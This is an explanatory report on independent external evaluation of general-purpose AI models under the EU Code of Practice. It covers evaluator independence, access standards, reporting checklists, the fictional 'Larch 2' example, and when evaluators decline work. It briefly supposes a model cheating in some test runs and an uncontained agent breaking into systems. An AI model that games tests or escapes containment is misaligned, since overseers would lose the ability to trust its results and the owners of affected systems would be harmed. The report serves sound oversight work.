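The Code requires a signatory's outside evaluator to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and to reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control. A large consulting firm such as Accenture might meet this requirement, because a joint business with Anthropic need not make it dependent on Anthropic. But the same business would count as a contractual tie if the Commission were considering Accenture for an Article 92 evaluation.

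The AI Office has proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence to make such judgements more predictable. It presented the proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The participants broadly welcomed it but asked, among other things, how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may still change.

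The AI Office's first formal step was to ask developers for information about model safety, security and independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can move to an evaluation under Article 92. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.

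Legal access is useful only if an evaluator has staff who can use it. When the European Commission published the Code, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They contrasted the AI Office's recruitment with that of the UK institute, which has no regulations to enforce but pays unusually well for a government body and seeks out candidates directly.

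### AEF-1 and other voluntary standards

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard AEF-1 sets out "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. One, as Charnock and colleagues report, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The standard also recommends that evaluators receive system prompts, information about training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities, where relevant. If customers can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well.

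With a shared standard, evaluators don't have to negotiate every term anew, and they can cite it when a developer offers less. But the word "sufficient" is as open to dispute as "appropriate" in the Code. Charnock and colleagues object that both documents indicate which kinds of access might be enough, but not when each is necessary.

The rule on fine-tuning suits the product because it gives evaluators the same tool as customers. But if Larch 2, the fictional model from earlier sections, had no fine-tuning service, this rule alone would not give evaluators fine-tuning access, even if the threat model included someone who steals the weights and can train them at will. The evaluators would have to argue for it under the general condition of sufficient access.

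AEF-1 is separate from the Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators. No official standard exists yet for these evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop in January 2027 on what access they need, who should grade them, and when a developer may redact or delay their findings. Until regulators answer these questions, developers set their own terms, as Anthropic does with its three tiers for evaluators.

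Governments have also issued voluntary guidance. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, calls outside evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI. NIST's AI 800-1 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence are also voluntary, so an evaluator can't use them to force a developer to grant access.

### What a report must disclose

An evaluator who got less access than a standard recommends can still publish a useful report, as long as readers can tell what access was missing. The European Commission's Code requires signatories to describe the access and resources that internal and outside evaluators received. They must also explain how they elicited the model's abilities, and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model.

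The developer must report this information to the AI Office by the time it releases the model, or in some cases up to 15 business days later. The public gets only a summary, and only if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office may therefore have little chance to check an evaluation before release, and outsiders may never see the details.

The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to show what the tasks looked like but not to check the scoring. If the model cheated in 10% of runs, five samples would include at least one case of cheating only 41% of the time.

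For public reports, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities, though much of it also applies to hacking tests. Its checklist has six parts:

1. The threat model, an example question, and what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying capability.
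2. The number and type of questions, and who or what graded the answers.
3. The exact model versions, the safeguards active during testing, and the elicitation methods.
4. Typical and best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
5. The people who provided the human baseline and how well they did, or the reason for having no baseline.
6. The conclusions, what evidence would overturn them, and any notable disagreement about them.

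The item on ruling a capability in or out prevents a developer from deciding what counts as dangerous after seeing the score. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss would have had trouble meeting this item, since the company said it had set thresholds in advance but didn't disclose them. The last part of the checklist also covers how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release, because a result that arrives the evening before a launch is unlikely to change the decision.

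Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving them out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and publishing a statement from that party. That statement is stronger evidence than the developer's own assurance, but readers still have to trust someone who has seen details they can't.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could complete the checklist for a badly designed test, though an honest report would make the flaws easier to find. The checklist also has no item for how long the evaluators had access to the model, and it covers graders and baseline participants but not the other people who ran the tests.

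In 2025, Staufer and colleagues proposed a reporting format called Audit Cards. According to McCaslin and colleagues' summary, the cards record the circumstances of an evaluation, including limits on resources such as computing and data, and independent checks such as audit trails and peer review. The table below combines these proposals with the Code's rule on reporting access, and adds terms that mattered in earlier cases, such as a publication veto. The Larch 2 entries are invented.

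| Subject | What the report should state | Example for Larch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Model version, safeguards, prompts, tools, scaffold, attempts | Helpful-only build of 14 September, classifiers disabled, 20 runs with a limit of 100 million tokens each |
| Access | What the evaluators could do and see, and which requests the developer refused | Queries and raw chain of thought through an API; developer refused fine-tuning |
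| Information | Documents received, and facts that rest on the developer's word | System prompt and safeguards list; developer attested that the build was final |
| Time | Days with the model, days lost, and days between the results and release | 20 business days, two lost to a broken tool; results six days before release |
| Team | Size, skills, missing skills, and ties to the developer | Two engineers and a security expert; no statistician; developer donated tokens |
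| Review | Who checked the work, and who could redact or block the report | One outside reviewer; developer could redact security details only |

A report should disclose any access requests the developer refused, which are easy to leave out but often the most informative. "The evaluators queried the model" and "the evaluators asked to fine-tune the model and the developer refused" describe the same access, but only the second shows that the evaluators considered the test incomplete. The report should also explain how each gap in access could have changed the result, since few readers will know why the lack of a helpful-only model matters.

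### Rewriting an overclaim

Suppose all 20 runs fail, and the developer's draft announcement contains this sentence:

> Independent testing confirmed that Larch 2 cannot carry out cyberattacks.

"Cyberattacks" covers far more than the one simulated network in the test. "Larch 2" could mean the product, although the evaluators tested a helpful-only build. "Cannot" ignores both the small number of runs and everything an attacker could do that the evaluators could not. "Confirmed" suggests that the evidence settled the matter. An accurate version would be:

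> In 20 runs through an API, a helpful-only build of Larch 2 never completed a simulated attack on a small company's network. Its success rate with the same tools could still be as high as about 14% per run, and possibly higher for an attacker who can fine-tune the model.

The 14% is the upper limit at 95% confidence, assuming independent runs. The new sentence doesn't cover the safeguards, which the helpful-only build didn't have. It identifies fine-tuning as the gap because the developer had refused to allow it. If the evaluators had been able to fine-tune the model on good demonstrations and it had still failed, they could have replaced the final clause with a description of that training.

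If a developer objects that nobody will print such a long sentence, a shorter one can still be accurate: "Larch 2 failed all 20 attempts at one simulated attack, too few to rule out occasional success." The evaluators should write the shorter version themselves and agree on it with the developer before testing starts, because journalists and customers are more likely to see the announcement than the report.

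### When to decline the work

Publishing with caveats is the right choice when readers can still learn something from the result. An evaluator who finds a working exploit in four days should report it, even though the test was short. Declining makes more sense when the developer wants reassurance that the test can't provide.

Suppose a developer wants evidence that its model can't help a novice produce a known pathogen, but offers only three days with the public product. If the test would miss this capability 90% of the time and never give a false alarm, a negative result would lower the probability that the model has it from 50% to only 47%. The developer could still announce that outside experts had tested the model. Caveats in the report would do little to correct the false reassurance, since headline results are often repeated without their conditions, as GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% was.

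The evaluator can first propose a narrower job. If the capability exists, the evaluator has a 10% chance of finding it in those three days, which may justify the effort when the danger is severe. The developer would have to agree in writing to describe the work as a brief search for problems and not to cite a negative result as evidence of safety. If the developer refuses, the evaluator should turn down the work.

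Caveats don't help if the developer can remove them, so an evaluator should produce a public assessment only if it can describe its access, the time it had and the requests the developer refused. Otherwise, it might still advise the developer privately, as long as neither side presents the advice as an independent evaluation.

Other shortcomings make the work unsafe or its results meaningless. A team that can't contain an agent shouldn't run it, because a caveat in the report doesn't protect the owner of a system that the agent breaks into. A team shouldn't grade protocols if none of its members can recognise a dangerous one. If an evaluator's pay depends on its findings, readers can't tell how much the money influenced those findings.

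The main argument against declining is that the developer may hire a less careful evaluator or none at all. This is a good reason to offer the narrower job before refusing. But accepting poor terms makes it easier for developers to offer them again, and best practice under the Code depends partly on what developers come to accept.

A signatory of the European Commission's Code may go without an outside evaluator only if its model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, or if it shows the AI Office that it searched early and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified. A developer whose terms were so poor that every evaluator refused shouldn't be able to rely on the second exception, since signatories separately commit to providing adequate access and time. The Code doesn't address that case directly, so the AI Office would have to decide.

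Evaluators can make that decision easier by putting their reasons for refusing in writing. They should secure the right to disclose a refusal before they receive anything confidential, because a non-disclosure agreement may cover even the fact that talks took place. The agreement should also state when they may withdraw. SecureBio agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra and got four. An evaluator whose contract set a minimum testing time could have stopped there or required the developer to extend the test.
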